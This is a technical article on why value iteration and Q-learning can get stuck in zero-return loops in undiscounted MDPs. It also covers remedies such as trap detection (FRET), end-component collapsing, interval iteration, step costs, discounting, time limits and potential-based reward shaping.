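Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, makes some use of these exits because it updates towards the estimate for the action that the agent actually takes next, which is sometimes the exit. The long-run estimate for walking, w, satisfies w = 0.95w + 0.05 × 1, so w = 1 and the false value disappears in the limit. But with step sizes below 1, the estimates approach 1 from above and never reach it, so walking remains the greedy action and the agent still circles when exploration stops.

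### Why correct values aren't enough

Circling a zero-return loop is greedy even when the values are correct. In the rule for loops, adding up one inequality for each action on a loop gave 0 ≥ the loop return. If the loop return is zero, this becomes 0 ≥ 0, so none of the inequalities can be strict. Every action on the loop therefore attains the maximum in its state in every finite solution, correct or false.

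In the solution V = 3, leaving looks worse than walking, while in the solution V = 1 the two look equally good. An agent that breaks this tie at random leaves with probability 1/2 on each visit to A, so it reaches the goal with probability 1. An agent that always takes the first tied action on its list may never leave. In practice, rounding errors often break the tie, and an estimate of 1.0000001 for walking is enough to keep a greedy agent circling.

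A and B are not a trap at V = 1 under Kolobov and colleagues' definition, because one of the arrows in the greedy graph leads to the goal. In *Revisiting Goal Probability Analysis in Probabilistic Planning*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016) also try a test that uses only the current policy's actions. If the policy is to walk, that test detects the loop at V = 1 too.

Nearly correct values can mislead an agent even when there is no loop it could follow forever. In another example from Brázdil and colleagues, one action reaches the target with probability ½ and otherwise fails. The other never reaches the target; it fails with probability ¼ and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The second action's upper bound starts at 1 and falls to 0.75 and then 0.5625. A program that allows an error of 0.1 can stop there, since the state's true value is 0.5. But an agent that chooses the action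 with the highest upper bound then repeats the second action until it fails.

### Rewards inside a trap are zero

Kolobov and colleagues prove that if the values solve the Bellman equation, all moves within a transient trap have zero reward. They assume that under every policy the positive rewards alone have a finite expected sum.

To prove it, let the agent choose at random among the greedy actions in each state. It stays in the trap forever and takes each of these actions infinitely often. If one of them had a positive reward, the positive rewards would add up to infinity, which the assumption forbids. So none of these actions has a positive reward.

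Now suppose that one of the rewards is negative. Since none is positive, the expected total reward falls without limit. But a greedy action satisfies V(s) = reward + expected V(next state). Applying this equation t times gives an expected total over t steps of V(s) minus the expected value of the state reached at step t. This difference stays bounded because the trap has finitely many states, each with a finite value, which contradicts the unlimited fall. Every reward is therefore zero.

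All states in the trap have the same value, such as the 3 in the two rooms. With zero rewards, the value of each state is the average value of the states that follow it. If a state has the highest value in the trap, every state that can follow it must have that value too, or the average would be lower. The same is true of their successors, and so on through the whole trap.

The published lemma covers every action that stays inside the trap, but the proof works only for greedy ones. Suppose the agent could also take a slow route from A to B with a reward of −5. If both rooms have a value of 3, A and B would still be a trap, and this action stays inside it, but its reward isn't zero.

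Without the assumption about positive rewards, an agent can also get stuck in a loop whose individual rewards are not zero. Suppose walking from A to B earns +1 and walking back earns −1. The rewards in each loop sum to zero, but the positive rewards alone add up to infinity as the agent repeats the loop. Values of 3 for A and 2 for B then solve the Bellman equation, and the agent keeps circling.

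In his thesis, Kolobov makes zero rewards part of the definition of a trap, so he no longer needs the lemma to establish them.

### Maximising the chance of success

Traps are especially common when the only aim is to maximise the probability of success, as in the reactor shutdown described earlier. Kolobov and colleagues choose this objective because it is hard to estimate a cost for every adjustment of the rods and the coolant, and above all a penalty for failure, as the alternative requires. But when no action has a cost, any two actions that undo each other form a zero-return loop.

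Starting value iteration optimistically, with a value of 1 for every state, makes this worse. These values are safe upper bounds because no probability exceeds 1. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) points out that a value of 1 everywhere always solves the Bellman equation for this objective, while the true probabilities are the equation's smallest solution. Value iteration therefore never changes the starting values, and it assigns certain success even to rooms C and D, from which success is impossible.

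According to Steinmetz and colleagues, the best initial values known for planners are 0 for states that a separate test proves hopeless and 1 for the rest. Almost every action is then greedy at first, and the greedy graph covers nearly all the states the agent could reach.

Some tasks of this kind have no loops and therefore no traps. For example, if every action uses up part of a fixed budget and the state records what remains, no state can recur. Steinmetz and colleagues also study loop-free simulated attacks on computer networks, in which the attacker may try each exploit at most once.

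### Other reasons for never reaching the goal

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines a dead end as a state from which no policy has any chance of reaching the goal. Whether a state is a dead end depends only on the environment, not on the values the agent has learned. Every state in a permanent trap is a dead end, but A and B are not, even when the agent never leaves them.

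Not every dead end belongs to a trap. If each move between C and D cost 0.5, the agent couldn't get out, but repeated updates would lower the values of both rooms without limit. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld show that heuristic search can then avoid dead ends using ordinary Bellman updates, provided that some policy is certain to reach the goal from the initial state and every policy that might not reach it has infinite expected cost from that state. The search lowers the values of dead ends until no greedy policy visits them. When moves are free, these values don't change.

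An agent may also enter a dead end by mistake while it explores. A robot that has never seen a staircase may fall down one and be unable to continue. This can happen without any false value, because the robot didn't know what the action would do. If someone puts it back at the start and records the fall as a failure, it can learn to avoid the stairs. A trapped agent that is put back at the start still has the same values, so it returns to the same loop.

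In a positive circuit, by contrast, the agent gets more reward by circling. If each walk between A and B gives 0.1, eleven walks give more than the exit's single +1, and the best return is infinite. The values rise on every lap and never converge. A and B then fit the 2011 definition of a trap, which depends only on greedy moves, but not the one in Kolobov's thesis, which requires zero rewards. In a zero-reward trap with an exit that gives +1, the agent would get a higher return by leaving, so correcting its values and breaking the tie in favour of leaving would solve the problem. In a positive circuit, the agent is already maximising the reward it was given, and only a change to the reward or the objective would make it leave. Positive circuits occur in practice when people's feedback supplies the reward.

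## How can traps be removed when the reward is known?

In the two rooms with an exit reward of +1, an agent that values both rooms at 3 keeps walking between them because no update lowers those values. A low starting estimate would avoid the problem, but heuristic search and optimistic exploration need a high one. Four remedies work with a high starting estimate. The first finds traps and corrects their values directly. The other three each change the problem slightly, by adding a step cost, a discount or a time limit, so that ordinary updates correct the values.

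### Finding traps and overwriting their values

Kolobov and colleagues call their method FRET, for "find, revise, eliminate traps". It starts from an optimistic estimate and alternates between two stages. First, heuristic search updates the estimate until every state that a greedy policy can visit satisfies the Bellman equation. Then FRET builds the greedy graph and looks for traps. If a trap has no exit, FRET assigns −∞ to all its states. Otherwise, it assigns them the value of the best exit under the current estimates. FRET stops when the greedy graph contains no trap.

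The only exit from the two rooms leaves from A and is worth 1, so FRET lowers the value of both rooms from 3 to 1 in one step.

The earlier example with two pairs of states takes three rounds. The agent starts in s₀. It can enter the pair s₁ and s₂, which it can never leave, or the pair s₃ and s₄, from which it can exit to the goal with a reward of −1. The published values are consistent with a reward of 2 for entering the first pair and 0.5 for entering the second. The table shows the values after the search stage of each round.

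| Round | s₀ | s₁, s₂ | s₃, s₄ | Trap found | New value of the trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | s₁ and s₂ | −∞ |
| 2 | 1.5 | −∞ | 1 | s₃ and s₄ | −1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −∞ | −1 | none | |

In round 1 the search changes nothing, because the starting values already solve the Bellman equation. Once the first pair has the value −∞, the best option in s₀ is to enter the second pair, which gives a value of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. That pair is also a trap until its value drops to the value of its exit.

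Lowering a trap's value to that of its best exit never makes the estimate too low. Any policy that gets from the trap to the goal must leave by some exit, and the agent can reach the best one from anywhere in the trap without losing reward. Because the estimates are optimistic, the best exit's estimated value is at least its true value. The trap's new value is also strictly lower than the old one, because no exit was greedy.

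Kolobov and colleagues prove that FRET converges to V̂ from any admissible start, assuming that some policy is certain to reach the goal from the initial state and that the positive rewards alone have a finite expected sum under every policy. They later stated that, when the only objective is to maximise the probability of success, value iteration with the same trap correction works from any starting estimate. This requires the updates to settle before each search for traps. The order of updates therefore still matters, because simultaneous updates of the two rooms may never settle, as happened from the start (0, 5).

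A program could instead merge each potential trap into a single state before it starts. But finding them all generally means visiting every state, which uses as much memory as value iteration started from low values. FRET looks for traps only among the states that greedy policies reach.

### How well trap removal works in practice

The first test of FRET was the earlier comparison with value iteration, on a set of competition problems called Exploding Blocks World. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, point out that only FRET used a program that recognises dead ends. Its advantage may therefore have come mostly from skipping those states rather than from its search.

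Their own study covers 1,089 problem instances from planning competitions, planning with limited resources and simulated attacks on computer networks. Heuristic search raised total coverage, a measure of how many instances a method solves, by 9% even when it started every state's value at 1. With dead-end detection, the gain was 12%. So the search helps by itself, though less than the first test suggested.

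A change to FRET made a much larger difference, raising coverage on the instances with loops by 32%. The original version examines every greedy action, which covers almost the whole problem when nearly all states start with a value of 1. Steinmetz and colleagues follow only the actions that the current policy takes. This may find fewer traps per round, but each round takes much less computation, and many of the traps it misses never matter.

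The new version also resolves ties. It detects the walking loop even when both rooms have their correct value of 1, then merges A and B into one state whose only remaining action is to leave.

### Collapsing end components and closing in from both sides

Probabilistic model checking computes guarantees about systems with random behaviour, such as the probability that a protocol eventually delivers a file. Model checkers often remove traps before computing values. They find the maximal end components, which are end components not contained in a larger one, and replace each with a single state. This state keeps the actions that can lead out of the component and drops those that stay inside. A component with no way out counts as failure, unless it is the target.

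Brázdil and colleagues prove that collapsing leaves the best probability of reaching the target unchanged. An agent inside an end component can reach any of its states with probability 1, so it can get to any exit. In their earlier two-state example, the upper bound for moving stayed at 1 forever. After collapsing, the exit is the only action left, and one update brings both bounds to ½.

Traps are treated differently when the agent wants to avoid the target. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a risky state leads to the target or into a loop with equal probability. From the loop, the agent can return to the risky state or stay where it is. An agent that wants to reach the target keeps returning to the risky state until it succeeds, which happens with probability 1.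 If the agent wants to avoid the target, it stays in the loop and reaches the target with probability only ½. The whole loop then counts as safe and gets the value 0.

Even without traps, value iteration has no reliable stopping rule. Suppose an agent's only action reaches the target with probability 0.0000005, fails with the same probability and otherwise changes nothing. The true probability of success is ½. The first update raises the estimate from 0 to 0.0000005. A program that stops when the change is below 0.000001 would stop there, with an error of almost ½.

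Haddad and Monmege's interval iteration solves this by running value iteration twice, once from a lower bound and once from an upper bound. The lower bound starts at 1 for the target and 0 elsewhere, and the upper bound starts at 0 for failure and 1 elsewhere. The program stops when the two bounds are close enough. In the example just given, the bounds after one update are 0.0000005 and 0.9999995, so the program continues, and it needs about 14 million updates to bring them within 0.000001 of each other.

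The method works because every policy in the collapsed problem eventually ends in the target or in failure. Let η be the smallest transition probability, and let I be a number of steps within which every policy has some chance of finishing. That chance is at least η^I, so the gap between the bounds after nI updates is at most (1 − η^I)ⁿ. If η = 0.1 and I = 3, about 41,000 updates guarantee a gap below 0.000001. Kohlen and colleagues report that most problems converge much faster than this.

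The proof was checked by computer, and the program derived from it rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up so that rounding errors can't invalidate the answer. The program ran as fast as unverified programs on 49 benchmark instances. The step that collapses end components is not yet part of the verified program. The tests also provide little evidence about traps because, as *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* points out, the benchmark collection they come from contains no troublesome end components.

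### Checking an answer without trusting the program

In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, the program instead supplies a certificate that a simpler program can check. One update is enough to check an upper bound x. If the update raises no value, x is at least the true probability in every state, because the true probabilities are the smallest solution.

A certificate for a lower bound needs more than values that don't fall when updated, because a false solution also passes that test. For example, if the exit succeeds with probability ½, values of 1 for both states pass, yet they are twice the true probability. The certificate therefore also gives each state a rank, which is an upper bound on the number of steps to the target along some possible path. The path can use only actions that don't lower the claimed value, and every state with a positive value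 must have a finite rank.

If the claimed value is 1 for both states, only moving between them preserves it, and that never leads to the target. Each state's rank would have to be larger than the other's, so no finite ranks exist and the checker rejects the claim. If the claimed value is ½ for both states, taking the exit also preserves the value. The state with the exit gets rank 1, the other gets rank 2, and the checker accepts the claim.

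The tests included 71 models from other sources to make up for the missing end components. At least one of two algorithms solved and certified 396 of 447 instances. Producing certificates typically took up to twice as long as only solving the problem when using exact arithmetic, and 1.5 to 4 times as long when using interval iteration. Ordinary rounding produced many invalid certificates. Rounding in the safe direction reduced their number, as did averaging each new estimate with the old one.

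*Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) applies the same correction as FRET to games in which two players choose their moves at the same time. A player may have to randomise, so the simpler treatment of end components used when players take turns does not work. The method instead finds sets of states where play can get stuck and repeatedly lowers their upper bounds to the best value available on leaving. This gave value iteration its first sound stopping rule for such games.

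For control problems, *Value iteration with stopping criterion* (2026) bounds the distance from the optimum, and the bounds stay finite at γ = 1. Most of its results allow a starting estimate on either side of the optimum, but they assume exact updates. In the two-room example, the update leaves a starting estimate of 5 unchanged even though it is wrong by 4, so no bound based only on the size of the latest change can hold there. Bounds of this kind need other assumptions to rule out free loops.

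A learning agent can also use a collapsed model. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) does so for tasks that involve visiting certain states repeatedly. Such a task may require the agent to stay in a component, so the collapsed model adds an action for staying in some components. To collapse a component, the agent must know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If it has never seen a component's rare exit, it may wrongly treat that component as closed.

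### Charging for every step

Adding a step cost removes traps without having to find them first. Every zero-reward loop then loses reward, so false values fall each time the agent goes around one. Bertsekas and Yu proved that the altered Bellman equation has a single solution, which tends to V̂ as the step cost δ shrinks.

With δ = 0.01 and an exit reward of +1, the equations for the two rooms become

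V(A) = max(0.99, V(B) − 0.01), V(B) = V(A) − 0.01.

If the values of both rooms start at 3 and the program updates A and then B, each sweep lowers both values by about 0.02. After 101 sweeps they reach the solution, V(A) = 0.99 and V(B) = 0.98. Leaving from A is now worth 0.02 more than walking to B, so the step penalty also breaks the tie that remained at the correct undiscounted values.

A small δ reduces the return of the chosen policy only slightly. If the best terminating policy takes N steps on average, the step cost lowers its return by δN. The best policy in the altered problem is therefore at most δN worse than that policy in the original problem. With finitely many states and actions, a small enough δ causes no loss.

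How small the step cost δ must be depends on the task. In the earlier comparison of two routes, one succeeded at step 1 with probability 0.8 and the other at step 10 with probability 0.95. If failed runs take as long as successful ones, the routes are worth 0.79 and 0.85 with δ = 0.01, so the agent correctly takes the safer one. With δ = 0.02 they are worth 0.78 and 0.75, so it takes the riskier one. A step cost can even make quick failure attractive. With δ = 0.01, a ten-step attempt with a 5% chance of success is worth −0.05, while failing at the first step is worth −0.01.

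But a smaller δ takes longer to correct false values. At δ = 0.001, the two rooms need about 1,000 sweeps. Q-learning is slower, because each update moves an estimate only part of the way to its target. With a step size of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a greedy agent walks about 1,900 laps before it leaves. If the step size is 1/n at the nth update, as convergence theorems allow, it walks more than 10⁸⁰ laps, so the guarantee of convergence has no practical use here.

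False values are also hard to detect when δ is small. With δ = 0.01, values of 3 for both rooms violate the Bellman equation by only 0.01. A program that accepts errors of that size would stop before the first sweep, and a neural network could easily make such errors.

Ho and colleagues describe a related problem in a learner that assigns probabilities to possible Q-functions. They assume the conditions of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, which a step cost would ensure. If the Q-functions must fit the Bellman equation exactly, the learner rules out policies that never terminate. To make computation easier, Ho and colleagues also allow an approximate fit, but the learner may then give these policies substantial probability.

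Letting δ shrink during value iteration can make the final values exact, but only if δ shrinks slowly enough for the false values to fall. Suppose δ is 0.01 in the first sweep and halves after each sweep. The values then fall by less than 0.04 in total, so the values of both rooms stay close to 3.

Policy iteration avoids the wait because it computes each policy's return directly. Bertsekas and Yu's version starts from a terminating policy. Each round evaluates the current policy with a step cost, then switches to a greedy policy for the resulting values. The new policy's return, including the step cost, is at least as high as the old one's. A policy that never terminates would have a return of −∞ from some state, so the new policy also terminates. The step cost can therefore shrink each round, and the returns tend to V̂.

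Researchers who study regret, the total reward a learner loses compared with the best policy, use the same method. Tarbouriech and co-authors add a small amount to every cost when some costs may be zero. If the best policy takes N steps on average, adding δ to the cost of each step increases the regret over K episodes by at most δNK. With δ = 1/K, the increase is at most N, regardless of the number of episodes.

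A step cost is not enough for permanent traps, because it lowers their values without limit and value iteration over all states never converges. One solution is to set a penalty D for failure. Kolobov and colleagues found that applying D only in dead ends can give a state that might still reach the goal a lower value than a dead end. For example, suppose D = 100 and a state's only action has a reward of −1.01, reaches the goal with probability 0.01 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The state's value is −1.01 − 99 = −100.01, while a dead end's value is −100.

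One way to remove traps is to let the agent give up in any state for a reward of −D. The agent can then end the task from every state, and with a step cost the solution is unique. If D is large enough, the best policy first maximises the probability of success and then minimises the expected cost. If D is too small, the agent gives up on tasks that are worth finishing.

### Discounting slightly

A discount also restores a unique solution, by the contraction argument at the start. With γ = 0.99 and both rooms' values starting at 3, each in-place sweep multiplies the values by about 0.98. They reach V(A) = 1 and V(B) = 0.99 after 56 sweeps, whereas a step cost of 0.01 takes 101.

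The difference grows with the size of the error, because a discount removes a fixed proportion of a false value while a step cost removes a fixed amount. From a starting value of 300, the discount takes 285 sweeps and the step cost takes 14,951. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 doesn't change how a discount works, but δ would have to change with them. Neither remedy works when the learning steps are very small. With step sizes of 1/n, a discounted Q-learning agent would still walk more than 10⁴⁰ laps.

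The drawback of discounting is that it makes the agent prefer rewards that come soon. At γ = 0.99, an agent passes up a goal worth 2 for one worth 1 if the better goal is at least 69 steps further away. The agent chooses the safer of the two routes above only if γ is above about 0.981. A step cost also favours near goals, but it subtracts the same amount per step whatever the goal is worth. With a step cost of δ = 0.01, the agent goes up to 100 steps further for one extra unit of reward, whether that makes the goal worth 2 instead of 1 or 101 instead of 100. At γ = 0.99, the discounted agent would go up to 68 steps further in the first case and no further in the second.

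Discounting also makes permanent traps look harmless. In the example with two pairs of states, the values of s₁ and s₂ tend to 0, so the agent enters that pair for the reward of 2 and never reaches the goal. A step cost instead drives these values down without limit, so the agent eventually prefers the second pair. At δ = 0.01, this change in preference takes roughly 230 in-place sweeps from the original starting values.

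### Setting a time limit

If a task ends after a fixed number of steps, no agent can circle forever. For the Bellman equation to have a single solution, though, the state must include the time left. Write V(s, h) for the value of state s with h steps to go, and let V(s, 0) = 0. The equations for the two rooms are

V(A, h) = max(1, V(B, h − 1)), V(B, h) = V(A, h − 1).

Each value depends only on values with less time left, so a false value can't support itself through circular dependence. The program works upwards from h = 0 and computes every value once. A is worth 1 whenever at least one step remains. B is worth 1 with two or more steps left, but 0 with one because the agent can't get out in time.

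The same reasoning covers the tasks with a fixed budget described earlier, which Steinmetz and colleagues solve in a single backward pass.

If the state does not include the time, the result depends on whether the learner treats the cut-off as a real ending. Pardo and co-authors drew attention to this distinction in 2018. Suppose the limit is ten steps, both walking estimates are 3, and a Q-learning agent with full updates starts each episode in A. If it treats the cut-off as a real ending, its tenth step lowers the estimate for walking from B to 0. In the next episode, its first step lowers the estimate for walking from A to 0. The next time it is in A, it leaves.

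This frees the agent quickly but distorts other values. The single table entry for B can't be both 0 and 1, so it ends up somewhere in between, depending on how often time runs out there. In a larger task, an agent may come to avoid a good state because time often ran out there.

Many training programs stop each episode at a time limit so that the next one can start, although the task has no deadline. The learner should then ignore the cut-off and update its estimate for the last step towards the estimated value of the next state, as usual. But this restores the original Bellman equation with all its solutions. Both walking estimates stay at 3, so the agent spends every episode walking until time runs out.

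Including the time makes the problem larger. With a million states and a limit of 1,000 steps, the program needs a billion values. The agent may also delay leaving, because leaving and walking have the same value while plenty of time remains. It still reaches the goal, since leaving becomes strictly better once walking again would leave too little time to get there.

### Which value each remedy finds

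When the exit reward is −1, V̂ is −1 and V* is 0, so the remedies produce different values for A and B, as the table shows.

| Remedy | Exit reward +1 | Exit reward −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting traps | 1 and 1 | −1 and −1 |
| Step cost of 0.01 | 0.99 and 0.98 | −1.01 and −1.02 |
| Discount factor of 0.99 | 1 and 0.99 | 0 and 0 |
| Time limit, ten steps left | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Overwriting traps or penalizing each step makes the agent accept the negative reward for leaving and exit the trap, whereas a discount or a time limit makes it stay inside. Choosing a remedy only for its speed could therefore change what the agent does.

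If the agent may stay idle, a designer can keep V* and still get a unique solution. For problems with no positive rewards, Bertsekas and Yu transform the task into one that meets the conditions of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, so value iteration converges to V* from any initial values. Kolobov and colleagues use a similar method for certain tasks without a goal, treating closed regions with zero reward as goals.

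When the agent must leave, a time limit can still work if the penalty for missing the deadline is greater than 1. Combining a discount with a step cost is less reliable. At γ = 0.99 with a step cost of δ, walking forever is worth −100δ and leaving from A is worth −1 − δ, so the agent leaves only if δ is above about 0.0101. Without the discount, any positive step cost would be enough.

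## Does potential-based reward shaping remove the false solutions?

Reward shaping gives an agent extra rewards to guide its learning. Like a step cost or a discount, it can change which policy is best. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, because it earned the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

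Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a bicycle on a line. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end earns 100. If each step to the right also earns a bonus of 3, a step right and back earns 2 − 1 = 1. This is a positive circuit, so riding back and forth forever beats reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step to the left removes the problem, because a step right and back then earns 2 − 4 = −2, as it did without the bonus.

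### The theorem and its conditions

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell generalized this remedy. Their method adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to every reward, where Φ, called the potential, can be any function of the state. They proved that the original and shaped problems have the same optimal policies. On Klassen's line, Φ rises by 3 with each step to the right. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

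For γ = 1, Klassen lists two extra conditions:

- there is a goal state that the agent never leaves and where it receives no further reward;
- every policy reaches that state with probability 1 from every starting state.

The two rooms violate the condition on policies, and so does Klassen's bicycle, which can go back and forth forever. The grid world in which Ng, Harada and Russell tested shaping satisfies the condition because each move has a 20% chance of going in a random direction, so even an agent that tried to avoid the goal would eventually reach it.

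The proof uses this condition only at the end. It starts from the Bellman equation for the optimal Q-values, subtracts Φ(s) from both sides and rearranges to get the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. It then concludes that Q* − Φ must be the optimal Q-function of the shaped problem. A worked solution from Stanford University justifies this step by stating that only the optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation. That is true if every policy terminates, but it is false in the two rooms.

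### Why every false solution survives

Take γ = 1, and let Φ be zero at the goal. Going once round a loop s₁ → s₂ → … → sₙ → s₁ adds

[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + [Φ(s₁) − Φ(sₙ)] = 0

to the loop return, because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Every loop return therefore stays the same. With random transitions, the terms also cancel in the transition cycles of Guillot and Stauffer, because the agent enters each state as often as it leaves. Since the sign of the loop returns decides whether a deterministic problem has one solution, many or none, shaping can't change that verdict.

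A direct calculation gives more. Suppose V solves the original Bellman equation. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract the expected potential of the next state inside the maximum:

V(s) − Φ(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + expected Φ(next state) − Φ(s) + expected (V − Φ)(next state) ].

The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward, so V − Φ solves the shaped equation. Shaping the new problem with −Φ restores the original one, so each solution V of the original equation corresponds to exactly one solution V − Φ of the shaped equation. Shaping therefore subtracts Φ from each false solution but doesn't remove any. It also can't create a solution where a positive circuit rules one out.

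Suppose the two rooms with an exit reward of +1 have potentials Φ(A) = 5 and Φ(B) = 3. Leaving from A then earns 1 − 5 = −4, walking from A to B earns −2, and walking back earns +2. The original solutions gave both rooms the same value c, for any c ≥ 1. Shaping changes these to V(A) = c − 5 and V(B) = c − 3, still for every c ≥ 1.

Matching solutions also have the same greedy actions, because subtracting Φ(s) lowers the values of all actions in a state equally. The agent circles in the same places as before, but the circling is harder to detect because the walking rewards are no longer zero, so A and B no longer fit the definition of a trap in Kolobov's thesis. FRET's correction also fails if applied unchanged, because it would give both rooms the value of the best exit, −4, although B's correct value is −2.

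### Shaping as a choice of starting estimate

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards, while the other receives only the original rewards but starts with its estimate for every action in state s higher by the potential Φ(s). If both agents have the same experiences, every update changes their estimates by the same amount.

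The proof goes one update at a time. Suppose the two tables still differ by exactly Φ. At γ = 1, the learning error of the shaped agent is

r + Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a),

where s′ is the next state. The other agent has no shaping terms in its reward, but its estimates for s′ are higher by Φ(s′) and its estimate for s is higher by Φ(s), which gives the same sum. The two tables therefore still differ by Φ after the update. Nothing in this argument requires γ to be below 1.

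The agents also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, since adding Φ(s) to every estimate leaves the differences unchanged. Wiewiora points out that this covers greedy choice, greedy choice with occasional random actions, and the common softmax rule, which picks actions with higher estimates more often. He concludes that with a table of values, one can simply set the initial estimates to Φ instead of shaping the rewards. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against assuming the same equivalence for neural networks.

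The calculation with V and V − Φ also holds for estimates that are not solutions. Running value iteration from zero on the shaped rewards therefore gives the same result as running it from Φ on the original rewards and subtracting Φ at the end. So the potential affects which solution value iteration reaches in the same way that a starting estimate does.

With Φ(A) = 5 and Φ(B) = 3, starting the shaped values at zero is equivalent to starting the unshaped values at the bad start (5, 3). As before, the values settle at a false solution if the rooms are updated one at a time. If both are updated at once, the shaped values alternate forever between (0, 0) and (−2, 2).

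Q-learning has the same problem. Suppose the step size is ½ and every episode starts in A. If the agent leaves in the first episode, its estimate for leaving drops from 0 to −2. In the next episode it walks, and its estimates for walking from A and from B approach −4/3 and 2/3. Since −4/3 is above −2, a greedy agent never leaves again.

A pessimistic potential (nowhere above V̂) is safe for exact updates in any order, because using it is equivalent to starting at or below V̂. For example, if Φ is minus the number of steps to the goal, then Φ(A) = −1 and Φ(B) = −2. With shaping, leaving earns 2, walking from A to B earns −1, and walking back earns 1. Value iteration from zero reaches (2, 3) in two updates, and adding Φ back gives the correct values, (1, 1).

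However, low estimates can slow exploration. Wiewiora cites earlier work in which a learner that starts below the optimal values may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. In deterministic environments, an optimistic start makes that time polynomial. The shape of the potential can help. With minus the distance as potential, the agent's first walk from A to B lowers its estimate for walking, so it leaves on its next visit to A. A potential of −1 in both rooms is just as pessimistic but doesn't help in this way, because walking then earns zero and its estimate never changes.

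### The potential at the goal

All this assumed that Φ is zero at the goal. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explains why. Over a run that ends in state s_N after N steps, the shaping rewards add up to

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent's choices can't affect Φ(s₀), but they can affect where the run ends. In Grześ's example, an agent can choose between a goal with a reward of 0 and one with a reward of 100. If the potentials of these goals are 1,000 and 10, respectively, and the starting state has potential 0, the shaped rewards at γ = 1 are 1,000 and 110, so the agent picks the goal with no reward. It makes the same mistake at any γ above 10/99, so discounting helps only if it is extreme.

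Setting Φ to zero at every goal solves this, because the shaping reward on the last step then cancels whatever potential the agent has built up on the way. Leaving out that last shaping reward, as Grześ once proposed, does not solve it, because the states just before the goals can have different potentials too.

For shortest-path problems in which the agent always reaches some goal, Grześ shows that the goals can have any constant potential, provided it is the same for all of them. This is why Klassen can give the goal on his line a potential of 9.

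The zero potential also prevents shaping from creating an incentive to end in the goal rather than in some other terminal state, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. That incentive has to come from the original reward.

Grześ applies the same rule to a state where a time limit ends the run, which is correct if the learner treats the cut-off as a real ending. A learner that ignores the cut-off and continues from the estimated value of the next state should use that state's ordinary potential. Otherwise, shaping is no longer equivalent to a starting estimate.

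### Agents that never reach the goal

An agent that circles forever never reaches a terminal state, where the potential is zero. After t steps, its shaped return differs from its original return by γᵗΦ(s_t) − Φ(s₀). The first term goes to zero with discounting, but at γ = 1 it remains, so the shaped reward can favour circling.

The table shows this for the two rooms with an exit reward of +1. When the running total from walking forever has no limit, the last column gives the worst value the total keeps returning to, following the convention of Bertsekas and Yu.

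| Φ(A), Φ(B) | Reward for leaving | A to B | B to A | Return from A, leaving | Return from A, walking forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 5, 3 | −4 | −2 | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| −1, −2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

A potential of 2 in both rooms turns the problem into the version with an exit reward of −1, where the best policy is to walk forever. So without the condition that every policy terminates, the theorem's conclusion can be false, even if the learner finds V* exactly.

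Shaping shifts the returns of all terminating policies from state s by −Φ(s), so the policies' ranking does not change, and the best terminating value of the shaped problem is V̂ − Φ. If the potential is pessimistic, meaning that Φ is nowhere above V̂, then V̂ − Φ is never negative. By the result of Bertsekas and Yu, no policy can then do better, including one that circles forever, and value iteration from zero finds the best terminating value.

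That is a drawback if the designer is content to let the agent stay idle. With an exit reward of −1, a potential of −2 in both rooms raises the reward for leaving to +1, so the agent does best to leave.

### Why a step cost succeeds where shaping fails

A penalty of δ per step removes the false solutions because it lowers the return of an n-step loop by nδ. No potential can have the same effect at γ = 1. It would have to fall by δ on every step and so be nδ lower after a full loop, but the loop ends in the state where it began, so the potential must be unchanged.

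With discounting, a potential can have the same effect as a step cost on every step except the last. Müller and Kudenko note that a constant potential of b/(γ − 1) adds b to every reward before the final step. To get a step cost of 0.01, the potential must be 1 at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.999. The required potential grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and at γ = 1 a constant potential adds nothing until the agent finishes.

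A programmer can also change the loop returns by accidentally leaving a factor of 0.99 in the shaping term while learning without a discount. With potentials of 5 and 3, a lap of the two rooms then loses 0.08, which happens to work like a step cost. With potentials of −1 and −2, a lap gains 0.03, so the pessimistic potential that was safe now creates a positive circuit.

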